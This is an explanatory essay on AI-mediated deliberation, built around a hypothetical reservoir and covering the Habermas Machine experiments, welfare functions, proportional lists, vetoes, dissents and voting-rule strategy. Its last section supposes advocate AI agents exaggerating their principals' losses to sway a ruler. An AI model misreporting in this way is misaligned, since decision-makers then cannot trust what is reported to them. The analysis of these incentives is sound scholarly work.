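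The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they saw it last, after putting in more work, so the researchers had new groups write critiques and then rank statements the AI had generated with and without those critiques. The groups ranked the statements generated with the critiques higher. This gives an aggregator a reason to send the draft back to the advocates before the ruler sees it.

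The discussions also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. If one person in a group of five changes sides, the score moves by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read and rated each other's opinions, with no mediator, did not come closer together.

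This effect may not be specific to the AI mediator, since an exploratory analysis found a similar convergence in discussions where the human mediator's statement had won. The effect would also matter less if advocates read the statements and the people they represent did not.

The final experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023 with 200 people, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They spent an hour a week for three weeks on nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments, and agreement again rose. On some questions, groups that had no contact with each other moved in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did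 not change.

No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments, although DeepMind has published the questions and the data. The method has also had little use outside experiments. Habermolt, the website where agents deliberate for absent users, is based on it, and the 2026 paper mentions that a similar tool has shown early promise in helping to draft Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts. People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, although they judged the idea without seeing an AI's work.

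The results come from one laboratory, which tested its own machine on groups of up to five people who had nothing at stake. The models are also old. In 2024, the fine-tuned Chinchilla outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model that had received only instructions. Given only instructions, today's models might well do better than the fine-tuned Chinchilla did.

### Who moves, the text or the people?

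About 77 per cent of the discussions in the main experiments began with a divided group. To see whose opinions shaped the statement, the researchers used text embeddings to place every opinion and every statement on a line from agreement to disagreement with a proposal. They then treated the statement's position as a mixture of the two sides:

statement = w × minority + (1 − w) × majority

Here w is the minority's weight. Suppose the majority's opinions average +1, in favour of the dam, and the minority's average −1, against it. A statement at +0.42 then has w = 0.29, and one at +0.28 has w = 0.36.

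In the experiments, minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average. The first statements gave them an average weight of 0.29, equal to their share, and this rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

Sharoff correctly reports that support rose more for majority positions, even though the statements gave minorities more than their share of the text. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the divided discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Perhaps people give way more readily once the text acknowledges their concerns. Sharoff's chapter also describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, when only the 200 in the virtual assembly were.

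Random switching probably does not explain the drift towards the majority. If people changed sides at random, minorities would gain more often than majorities, because a majority has more members to lose. Repeated exposure to majority-leaning statements does not seem to explain it either, since groups that saw more of them did not move further towards the majority.

A weight of 0.36 also reveals less about objections than it seems to, because the line from agreement to disagreement captures only whether a text is for or against the dam. The mediator could raise the minority's weight by writing that the reservoir should go ahead "with great caution", without mentioning the fault under the site. The line is a rough measure even of being for or against, since the positions of people's written opinions accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the ratings they gave when asked directly. The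 average also hides differences between critiques, and Jarrett and colleagues saw the mediator disregard the outlying ones.

### The average member or the least satisfied one

An earlier version of the machine combined opinions differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had the reward model give each person a numerical score for each candidate, and combined the scores with a welfare function, a formula that turns many people's satisfaction into one number for the group. If u₁ to uₙ are the scores of n people, the group's welfare is

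W = ((u₁^(1−a) + … + uₙ^(1−a)) / n)^(1/(1−a))

The number a sets how much the formula cares about inequality. If a is 0, W is the average score, which a utilitarian would maximise. As a grows, low scores count for more, and when it is infinite, only the lowest score counts. The researchers call this last version Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to judge a society by how its worst-off members fare. (At a = 1 the formula breaks down, and multiplying the scores takes its place.)

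Suppose five people rate two statements, one firm and one mild, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four of them give the firm statement a 6, and the fifth gives it a 1. All five give the mild statement a 4, which means neutral.

| Rule | Firm statement | Mild statement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (a = 0) | 5 | 4 | Firm |
| Product (a = 1) | 1,296 | 1,024 | Firm |
| a = 2 | 3 | 4 | Mild |
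| Lowest score (a infinite) | 1 | 4 | Mild |

Averaging lets four people overrule the fifth, however strongly she objects. The lowest-score rule protects her, but here it selects a mild statement that nobody supports. A ruler that received only that statement would not learn what the four wanted or what she objected to.

The Rawlsian rule resembles Scanlon's comparison of individual complaints, except that the machine compares how much people dislike a text rather than what they stand to lose. A man who hates all dams could be the least satisfied person in a group even if a farmer in that group is about to lose her home, and the rule would then favor him over her.

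The choice of formula made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues had the model select statements by their average score, the product of their scores or their lowest score, and none of these rules did better by its own standard. The only clear result was that the lowest score was higher for statements chosen by average than for statements chosen by lowest score, the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers think that their model already pleased dissenters so well when it maximised the average that the other rules had little to add.

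Another possible explanation is that the 16 candidates were too similar. A voting rule can't select a bold statement if the generative model has drafted only cautious ones. The later machine did not guarantee variety either, because it excluded only exact duplicates. So for the reservoir, ensuring that the list includes a statement against building may matter more than how the aggregator counts the votes.

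Bakker and colleagues showed that the statements depend on whose opinions go in. They secretly left one or two people's opinions out of some statements. Those people rated their agreement with the results about half a point lower, on the seven-point scale, than the people whose opinions the machine had used. Both groups rated the quality of the writing about the same. An auditor could use this test to check whether an aggregator had taken the valley's objections into account.

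The later machine replaced scores with rankings. Scores are comparable only if one person's 6 means the same as another's, and they reward anyone who exaggerates. But a ranking doesn't show how much is at stake. If the farmer and a city customer are in the same group, each gets one ranking, even though her home is at stake and for him it is only a water bill. Whoever chooses the groups therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

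### Tables of ten

A group of five or ten is far smaller than the world's population of 8 billion. A language model can take in many more opinions at once, about a thousand in the case of Gemini 1.5, but nobody could easily check a statement drawn from that many texts. It might even contain opinions that no one had expressed.

Tessler and colleagues propose merging opinions in stages. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator writes a statement for each table, then merges the statements of every ten tables into one, treating each statement like one person's opinion. This leaves ten statements, which it merges in a final step. An early experiment used a similar method to have a language model summarise books. The books were too long for the model to read at once, so it summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries.

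Each level divides the number of texts by ten, so 8 billion objections need ten levels. After nine levels, eight statements remain, and the tenth merges them into one. Altogether the mediator would run 888,888,889 times. With 32 candidates per table and GPT-6 Luna in both roles, that would cost roughly $20 million at list prices, or about twice as much with a round of critiques.

The main attraction is that people can check the mediator's work. The farmer's advocate could compare her objection with her table's statement, then that statement with the one above it, and so on up to the ruler. At each level it would only need to read ten short texts and the statement the mediator made from them. If the orchard was first missing from the statement at the fourth level, the advocate could identify the mediator run that left it out.

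But the proposal leaves open how the reward model would work above the first level. At the first table, the model predicts how a person would rank the candidates. At the second level, it would have to predict how a whole table would rank them, which is difficult because a table may have no settled ranking. The seven neighbours chose demand A, although four of them preferred C. If the next level counts their statement as one participant who wants A, it misses the majority's preference for C, and dissent can disappear in this way at every level.

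The organisers would also have to decide who sits with whom. The 40,000 valley residents can produce a statement of their own after five levels if people are seated by where they live, but with random seating nearly every valley resident will share a table with nine people who would lose nothing.

All of this is conjecture. The experiments used groups of up to five people and only one level of merging, and Tessler and colleagues call for tests of whether the method works in real settings. Small trials would be easy to run. For example, researchers could merge 1,000 people's opinions in three levels and again in one, then ask the same people which result they would prefer to have sent.

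### Whether agreement is the right aim

Volpe, a philosopher writing in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2025, argues that a machine for producing consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusion. According to Zaghouani, part of Volpe's argument is that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not want deliberation organised to end in consensus, but saw consensus as a precondition of the kind of discussion that should guide deliberation.

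Whoever is right about Habermas, the criticism applies especially to objections. The three engineers' warning about the fault would be useless if it were reworded into something everybody can accept, such as a call for high safety standards. The refusal to give up the burial ground could also be lost, because a mediator that combines it with the farmer's demand for compensation may produce a request for a higher price.

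Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. People may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. The 2026 paper gives the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and treats the machine's outputs as proposals for further discussion. It would help the ruler to read in such a statement that the valley agrees the compensation is too low but disagrees about whether to build. But training rewarded the machine for writing statements people endorsed, and nothing in that reward specifically favours naming the disagreement.

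The same reward could make statements bland. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues found the machine's statements informative in small groups but warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short texts with little content. The more people have to accept a sentence, the fewer specific demands it can contain, as the statements on Habermolt showed.

Zaghouani would change what the machine optimizes. Each draft would have to include at least one minority critique and a line naming any unresolved conflict of values. The aggregator would give drafts points for endorsement, coverage of the main groups of opinion and representation of minorities, and subtract points for omitting important critiques. Participants would help set limits on these weights before the discussion, so that the ruler could not adjust them to get the statement it wanted. This seems a better target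 than endorsement alone for handling objections, but the design still needs testing.

Another complaint is that the participants never meet. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine keeps people in a private space where they only write and rate opinions. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiments' statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. If the man whose taps run dry had met the farmer, he might have been willing to pay more for his water so that she could have a new orchard.

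Private discussion has advantages too. People can say what they think without worrying about their neighbours' reactions. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwelcome pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had influenced the outcome. But they had written their own opinions and read the statements themselves, so the surveys are no evidence that the farmer would feel the same if her advocate did both for her. Low and colleagues point out that a mediator saves the organisers' time but not the participants', which is why they built agents to take the participants' place.

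Palomo Hernández also criticises how the researchers chose the questions. A language model generated them from a few examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. That is sensible in an experiment, but a ruler could exploit the power to choose the questions. If the ruler asks how to distribute the compensation, the mediator may find near-unanimous agreement without anyone having had a chance to say that the dam should not exist. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues more broadly that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political conflicts. A fair reply is that the participants could choose the question themselves, and with advocates they could do so with little effort.

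Finally, a ruler can present a consensus text as if everyone had agreed to it, a misuse that Bakker and colleagues warn about. The machine's style makes this easy. In one of their examples, three people considered whether to lower speed limits. Two were mostly content with the existing limits, and the third wanted lower ones because fast driving pollutes and kills. The machine's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," then recommended stricter enforcement and more education about fuel efficiency and pollution. The statement partly reflects the third person's reasons, but its "we" includes that person, who had wanted lower limits.

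The aggregator can make this misuse harder by attaching the rankings to every statement, along with the objections the statement leaves out. The ruler would then receive the seven neighbours' demand for compensation for three years of lost harvests with a note that four of them would rather it repaired the mains first.

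## How minority objections get lost and what protects them

Four of the seven neighbours would rather repair the mains, but the ruler will learn this only if every step preserves that fact. A minority objection can fail in three ways. A summary may omit it. If groups merge their views in stages, majorities may outvote it at each stage. Or it may reach the ruler word for word, and the ruler may decide that other things matter more.

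The valley is flooded in each case, but the remedies differ. A veto for people who would lose their homes might help residents whose objection the ruler has read and overridden, while a better summary would not. The veto would not help the three engineers, who live elsewhere and only need someone to read their warning about the fault.

### What summaries omit

The most direct evidence on omission comes from DeliberationBank, a dataset introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as tipping and refugee policy, and collected opinions on each from 300 people in the United States. Five language models summarised samples of these 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would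 want policymakers to use it.

People can't judge every summary, so the researchers trained a small model on these judgements to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. Its ratings had a modest correlation with people's, about 0.48 where 1 would be perfect, but the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge had a correlation of only about 0.20. They then used the trained model to score summaries written by 18 models. The scores rose with the number of opinions a model was given, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

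To test how minorities fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They counted people as a minority if they believed their opinion differed from most Americans'. All the models represented these people less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about two thirds of a point on the human judges' five-point scale.

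Some participants who believed they were in a minority had expressed a common view, writing only that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. The researchers therefore also used software to pick out the tenth of opinions that were least like others on the same side or topic. One person, for instance, welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, while randomly chosen groups showed almost no gap. The two minorities had fewer than 10 per cent of their members in common, so the bias is unlikely to result from how either one was defined.

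That bias may well be real, but it is small and doesn't prove that the summaries left anything out. A fair summary gives a rare view less room than a common one, so someone who holds the rare view may feel less well represented even if the summary includes it. The judge may also be less reliable for unusual opinions, since it can have learned from only a few of them. A tenth of 1,000 people is still 100 people. Three engineers among 8 billion people are more than 200 million times rarer, and their chances of being represented could be much worse.

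Leaving out a small group can also remove a whole type of concern. In the comments on US rules that Spangher and colleagues studied, no single group raised the full range of concerns. Industry wrote mainly about costs, law firms about the agency's legal authority, and labour unions about safety.

### Outvoted at every table

Suppose 10 per cent of the world's people oppose the reservoir. The aggregator seats all 8 billion at random at tables of ten, and each table passes on the view of its majority. Dissenters control a table if they hold at least six seats, and the chance of that is

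P = Σ C(10, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(10 − j), for j from 6 to 10, ≈ 0.000147

or about 1 table in 7,000. Of the 800 million tables, roughly 118,000 would send up a dissenting statement. At the next level, six of those statements would have to meet at one table, and the chance of this happening anywhere in the world is less than one in a trillion. Two rounds of voting are enough to erase 800 million people's view.

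A bigger dissenting minority, of 40 per cent, lasts only slightly longer. It wins 17 per cent of the tables at the first level, 0.24 per cent at the second and almost certainly none at the third.

An AI mediator can be less crude than this. After minorities criticised a draft, the Habermas Machine gave their views somewhat more of the text than their numbers warranted, and a statement can also record that some people disagree. But merging 8 billion opinions takes ten levels, and the note of disagreement has to survive every one. If it has a four in five chance of surviving each level, it reaches the ruler about one time in nine.

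The aggregator could instead seat people by opinion. The dissenters would then fill 80 million tables of their own, and one of the eight statements left after nine levels would be theirs. That statement would lose at the last table, but a ruler that read all eight would see it.

Seating by opinion isolates the dissenters, though. Nobody at their tables would point out a mistake in their objection, and people at other tables wouldn't hear it if it was right. Since advocates have time, they could perhaps argue at random tables first, then regroup by opinion to write the statements.

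Even this wouldn't protect small groups. After four levels, the valley's 40,000 residents would have four statements left, which would lose to six from elsewhere at the next table. The engineers would lose at their first table, where they would hold three of the ten seats.

### A guaranteed share of the list

These losses occur because the aggregator must produce a single statement. It could instead give the ruler a list, with places guaranteed for minority objections. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, combine voting theory with language models to do this. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes their method as the only one so far with a provable guarantee of representation.

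If n people are to have a list of k statements, any group of n/k people with a shared view has a claim to one of them. With 100 people and five statements, that means 20 people. The exact rule, which Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, starts by matching every person to one statement on the list, so that each statement stands for n/k people (rounded up or down if necessary). The list passes if it is possible to do this in such a way that no group exists for which all of the following are true:

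1. The group has at least n/k members.
2. There is some statement to which every member would give at least a certain rating.
3. Every member rates their own matched statement lower than that.

The statement in the second condition can be any statement somebody could write, even if nobody has proposed it. So an organiser can't satisfy the rule by excluding an awkward statement from consideration.

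The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the third condition fails as soon as one member is content. It protects larger groups better because it also applies to every part of a group, so fewer than n/k members can be left with a statement they rate below the required level. In a group ten times the minimum size, more than 90 per cent of members must therefore get a statement they rate at or above that level. In a group of exactly the minimum size, the rule guarantees this for only one member.

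The process that produces the list is simple:

1. Find the statement that does best with n/k of the people not yet matched, judged by the least enthusiastic of those n/k.
2. Add it to the list.
3. Match it to the n/k people who like it most, and set them aside.
4. Repeat with everyone else until the list is full.

If three statements have to represent twelve people from the valley, each statement stands for four people. Seven of the twelve want higher compensation, four want their village to move together, and one refuses to leave. The process might begin with a statement about compensation and match it to four of the seven. The next statement would be about keeping the village together, for the four who want that. The last statement has to suit the other three who want compensation and the one who refuses to leave as well as possible. It might be that nobody should have to leave before the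 ruler has agreed a price with them. The person who refuses to leave gets a compromise because each statement has to represent four people.

If n/k people would all give some statement a 5, the process matches at least one of them to a statement they would rate at least 5. When the process sets aside the first of them, the whole group is still there, so at least one available statement has n/k people who would rate it 5 or more. The process must choose that statement or one that does at least as well, so everyone matched to it, including that first member, would rate it at least 5.

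The proof assumes that a language model can predict everybody's ratings perfectly, always write the best statement, and consider everyone at once. Fish and colleagues show that random samples of people are enough if opinions have some structure, for example if people differ along a few dimensions such as religious or secular. The sample doesn't have to grow with the population, but the sample size in their proof grows with the fourth power of k, the number of statements. k⁴ is 625 for five statements and a trillion for 1,000, so the theorem is little help with a long list for 8 billion people, although smaller samples may work in practice.

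### Five statements about abortion

Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion in August 2024. They had 100 US residents describe their views at length and rate five example statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then wrote new statements and predicted how each person would rate them. When the researchers hid one of a person's five ratings from the model, its prediction was off by 0.93 points on average.

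Of the five statements on the final list, three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but called for it to be legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people rated the list, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement. Of the 100, 84 felt their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked it for five statements. That list scored 78, so the list with the guarantee did better by about six people in 100. Both scores overstate how well the lists did, because the researchers chose the matching that made the ratings as high as possible.

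Of the two lists, only the simpler one included a demand to criminalise abortion in all cases. Five people thought this demand captured their view exceptionally well and rated the statement matched to them lower. They had no claim to it, because a claim required a group of 20.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that language models predict preferences poorly on contested topics, where the method would be most valuable. The predictions about abortion, a contested topic, were fairly good, but the model had seen the person's ratings of four similar statements. An advocate could supply similar information if it had just interviewed its person about the reservoir, but probably not if it relied on old conversations. Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't depend on predictions. Participants would vote on the finished list and on statements written by other participants, and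 the organisers would adopt the list only if none of those statements revealed a group with a valid complaint.

The original method also ignores the length of statements. In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the list to a fixed number of words and give each group a share in proportion to its size. In their example, nine people hold a view and one person holds the opposite. A list with one equally long statement for each side would mislead readers about how common the views are, so their rule gives nine tenths of the words to the nine. They also prove that if the model errs and finds statements with only half as much support as the best possible ones, the guarantee covers only groups twice the usual size.

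Boehmer and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 80 drug reviews, and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each list had about 160 words. The method's lists scored higher on average than those of four simpler methods, but GPT-4o did the scoring and nobody asked the people themselves. By the same scores, 5 to 19 per cent of the alternative statements they checked still revealed a group with a valid complaint. The researchers want their work at most to inform decisions, not automate them.

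### Half a word for the valley

With 8 billion people and a list of 1,000 statements, a group needs 8 million members before the guarantee applies to it. For the valley's 40,000 residents to qualify, the list would need 200,000 statements, which would take a person about 670 hours to read at 50 words each. A superintelligent ruler could read it easily, but the residents would still all have to share a view, and the guarantee would cover only one resident. If the aggregator instead divided a 100,000-word report by population, the valley would get half a word.

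A long list also costs more to produce, because each new statement requires predictions about everyone still unmatched. A list of 1,000 statements takes about 4 trillion predictions, even if the model considers only one candidate statement for each place on the list. If each prediction uses 500 tokens, that costs $200 million at GPT-6 Luna's list price. A list of 200,000 would cost $40 billion, more than twice what the reservoir would save its customers if it only made water cheaper. Shortcuts would presumably lower these costs.

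Proportional representation of statements therefore does not protect a small group that faces grave harm. It gives each view attention in proportion to how many people hold it. That is reasonable if everyone has about the same amount at stake, but the valley's residents have far more at stake than nearly everyone else.

The simplest remedy is to change whose views the list has to represent. If it represented only the 30,040,000 people whom the plan directly affects, the valley would qualify for a place on a list of 751 statements. Better still, the valley could have its own list. If that list had 20 places, any 2,000 residents with a shared view would have a claim to one, so the growers, the shopkeepers and the people who refuse to leave could each appear. The choice of whom the aggregator must represent matters more than how cleverly it fills the list, so the ruler shouldn't make that choice.

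An audit of the list would also have to look at the valley separately. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, measure the share of people who approve of nothing on a list. If everyone in the world except the valley's residents approved of something on the list, that share would be 0.0005 per cent. Hafid and colleagues also calculate the share for each political group and report the median, so that one very dissatisfied group can't dominate the result. An audit for the reservoir would need to check the figure for the most dissatisfied group instead.

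### Agreement across camps

A proportional list can contain statements that contradict each other. Bridging methods instead look for statements that opposing camps both support. The best-known example is Polis, an online platform that has informed national policymaking in Taiwan. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software sorts participants into two to five groups that vote alike (*Bridging Systems*, 2023).

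For two groups, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines a statement's bridging score as the lower of the two groups' levels of support. (Polis multiplies the levels instead, which gives similar results.) If the cities and the valley were the two groups, the scores might look like this:

| Statement | Support in the cities | Support in the valley | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
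| Build the reservoir | 95% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Don't build the reservoir | 5% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Repair the leaking mains first | 60% | 90% | 0.60 |
| Pay growers for lost harvests | 75% | 80% | 0.75 |

The valley's support counts for as much as the cities', even though the cities have 750 times as many people. The ruler can't claim that everyone agrees on a plan the valley's people reject. But their main objection comes joint last on the list. A ruler that read only the top of the list would learn that everyone favours compensation, and could miss that 90 per cent of the valley's people don't want the dam.

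*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* gives evidence that statements may bridge a divide more by offering concrete solutions that both groups can endorse than by being vague enough for each side to read them in its own way. That makes bridging a good way to find alternatives such as repairing the mains, which might make the dam unnecessary.

Whether a minority is protected depends on which groups the method recognises. If software sorts 8 billion people into at most five groups, the valley will be a tiny part of one of them. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) takes the lowest support among a given set of population groups, so whoever specifies the groups decides who gets this protection. *Bridging Systems* leaves open how to tell divides that matter, such as deep political ones, from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians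 and people who enjoy fishing.

Hafid and colleagues compared these approaches on discussions about the right to protest, each with 100 to 300 people in the United States. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the statements with the most approvals left roughly as many people, or more, without a statement they approved of as choosing at random did. Bridging did better, and the proportional methods did best when the list was very short. A model had filled in the votes that participants never cast, but the findings held on a second dataset, from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK, where participants cast every vote themselves.

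None of this helps the engineers. Hafid and colleagues point out that a proportional list can ignore an opinion that is new but very unpopular. They also tested a method that tries to cover the whole range of opinion, and it had the fewest gaps. But it treats two statements as similar if people vote the same way on both. If almost everyone rejects both the warning about the fault and a claim that the dam will attract dragons, the method treats them as practically the same statement.

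### Rights and vetoes

A better list doesn't help the valley once the ruler has read its objection and decided against it. Sometimes the ruler will be right, and it may be right here if the reservoir would prevent 15,000 deaths a year. To protect the valley when the ruler is wrong, a constraint has to bind the ruler before it starts weighing the objection.

One option is a fixed right, such as a law that forbids the ruler to flood anyone's home before providing an equivalent one nearby. This protects one household as fully as 40,000, and it doesn't depend on a summary. But whoever writes the law has to foresee the harm, and a right strict enough to stop a dam built for cheaper water could also stop one that saves lives. A threshold, as for the burial ground, would reduce that danger, but somebody would have to decide whether a plan had reached it, and the ruler would want to make that decision.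 A right to a home also does nothing for the engineers, who have no home to lose.

A veto lets the people affected decide for themselves, so nobody has to foresee what they will mind. But giving one to every resident would effectively ban the dam. Even if each of the 40,000 independently had a 99.99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is less than 2 per cent. Some would also hold out for money. If the dam saves its customers $15 billion, the last resident to sign could demand most of it.

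In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any one deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. By the eighteenth century, deputies used this power so often that parliament could hardly legislate.

If the valley had a single veto, no resident could hold out as the last to sign. The residents together could still demand a large share of the savings, but that seems fair enough when the savings come from flooding their land. But they would need a voting rule, and under majority rule, neighbours who want the money could outvote those who refuse to give up the burial ground. Those who refuse would need a separate veto over the graves.

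More fundamentally, vetoes favour whoever prefers things as they are. If the cities have no safe water, the decision also directly affects the people who will die without the reservoir. It would seem only fair to give them a veto over not building, but then the two vetoes would rule out both options. Giving only the valley a veto would let 40,000 people block a project that saves 15,000 lives a year.

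One compromise is to let a minority delay a decision but not block it, as the UK's House of Lords can do with most bills for about a year. A year's delay would give the valley time to propose another site or persuade the cities to repair their mains. It would cost each customer $10 if the benefit is cheaper water, but 15,000 people would die if the benefit is safe water, so the length of the delay should depend on how much it would harm other people.

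### Dissents on the record

The easiest protection is to require the ruler to publish the losing objections next to its decision, in the objectors' own words so that a mediator couldn't soften them. Each advocate could check whether the list contains a statement its person accepts, and file a dissent if it doesn't. If one advocate in a million did so, there would be 8,000 dissents for journalists, courts and other advocates to search.

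A published dissent can prove right much later. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, and Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only one to dissent. His dissent protected nobody for most of the 58 years before the Court ruled against segregation in public schools in 1954.

Publishing the objections would help the engineers much more than the people of the burial ground. A geologist who has never heard of the valley could read the engineers' warning, check the survey and notice that nobody had drilled where they say the fault runs. But if the ruler publishes the other group's refusal to give up the burial ground and then floods it anyway, they still lose the graves they were trying to protect.

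The ruler may also punish dissenters for speaking up. The farmer might then want her advocate to leave out her name, but a detailed objection about one orchard identifies her anyway. The aggregator could show an independent body the full text and publish only a general version, though that would bring back the risk that a summary omits the detail that mattered.

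## Exaggeration by advocates and rules that discourage it

A farmer who fears punishment may want her advocate to understate her losses, but advocates will more often have a reason to exaggerate. If the ruler gives larger losses more weight, an advocate helps the farmer more by reporting a loss of $200,000 than by reporting the $100,000 she will actually lose. An advocate that is more loyal to the farmer has a stronger incentive to exaggerate.

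Suppose every advocate in the valley doubles its figures. A ruler that notices can halve them all, and nobody gains. But if one advocate reports a true loss of $100,000, the ruler will count it as $50,000, so even an honest farmer needs an advocate that exaggerates for the loss to be counted correctly. In practice, some advocates would double their figures and others would triple them, and the ruler could no longer tell a large loss from an exaggerated small one.

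Exaggeration is mainly a problem with claims. Engineers who exaggerate a fault line will be found out once somebody drills, and people who refuse to give up a burial ground don't have to give a number that they could exaggerate.

### Five people choose a water level

Suppose the ruler asks five people how deep the reservoir should be, and they want 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 metres. The average is 46. If the person who wants 20 reports 0 instead, the average falls to 42, which is closer to the depth she wants. The person who wants 90 has a similar reason to report a higher number.

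If the ruler accepts only reports between 0 and 100, the reports end up at the limits. The people who want 20, 30 and 40 report 0, the people who want 50 and 90 report 100, and the average is 40. Nobody can do better by changing their own report, because the person who wants 40 already has it and the others can't push the average any further their way. The ruler can't tell from the reports who wants 50 and who wants 90.

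Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, analyses this problem for a decision-maker that wants to suit everyone as well as possible but hasn't committed to a rule for using what people report. If it believes everybody, each of n reports has a weight of only 1/n, so anyone whose wishes differ from the expected average has a reason to exaggerate the difference. He proves that with two or more people, full honesty can't be an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour).

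His model also shows that a detailed questionnaire would help little. Suppose ten people choose between five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and their true opinions are spread evenly along the scale. In equilibrium, about 49 per cent are expected to choose each extreme, and less than 3 per cent to choose any of the three answers in between. The ruler would learn about as much from a yes-or-no question, which Kawamura finds robust, since people answering it can't exaggerate how strongly they feel. But the answers wouldn't distinguish people who would lose their homes from people who would lose a pleasant view.

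### Taking the median

The ruler could use the median (the middle report), which is 40 metres in the example. If the person who wants 20 reports 0, the median is still 40. She can move it only by reporting more than 40, which would make the reservoir deeper.

The median rule is therefore strategyproof, but only if the options lie on a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules under which people report only their favourite point. He showed that if such a rule is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and never picks an option when everybody would prefer another, it must take the median of people's reports together with some fixed ballots, which must be fewer than the voters.

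The fixed ballots could help the valley. If the ruler adds two ballots for 0 metres, the seven numbers are 0, 0, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90, and the median falls to 30. With four such ballots it falls to 20, so whoever wants the shallowest reservoir gets it. Still, nobody gains by lying, because the fixed ballots don't depend on the reports. Whoever sets the ballots decides how far the rule favours the valley, and should set them before knowing the reports.

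The median can reward lying when people's preferences don't decline steadily on either side of a single favourite point. If the question is where along the river to build, people may want the dam as far from their own village as possible, so each has a least favourite point instead of a favourite one. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) calls such preferences single-dipped and gives the siting of a prison as an example. The median can also reward lying when the question is how deep the water should be. A shopkeeper whose house would flood at 30 metres may want no reservoir at all, but prefer 50 metres to 40 because a deeper lake would attract tourists. If she truthfully reports 0, the median may be 40, but if she reports 90, it may rise to 50, so she gains by lying.

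The median also doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. If the person who wants 20 metres would lose her home at any greater depth, and the other four hardly care, the median is still 40. With 8 billion advocates, almost all would represent people far from the valley, so those people's preferences would determine the median.

### Why voting rules invite lies

Many of the ruler's choices are not points on a line. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to a voting rule if:

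1. At least three options can win.
2. People may rank the options in any order.
3. The rule picks one winner from the rankings, without using chance.

The only strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which the favourite of one fixed person always wins. (If there are only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof too.)

The theorem applies to the Schulze method, which Habermolt and the Habermas Machine use, once it has a fixed way of breaking ties. In the example of the seven neighbours, demand A (pay the growers for lost harvests) won, although the two shopkeepers' true ranking was B, C, A. If they both report C, B, A instead, demand C (repair the mains first) beats each of the others by four votes to three and wins. They prefer C to A, so they gain by lying. A lie by just one of them is enough to make A and C tie.

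The theorem doesn't show that lying usually helps the liar. To gain by lying, the shopkeepers had to know how the others would vote, which people in a large group rarely know. Advocates would know more than people usually do if they had all read each other's published objections.

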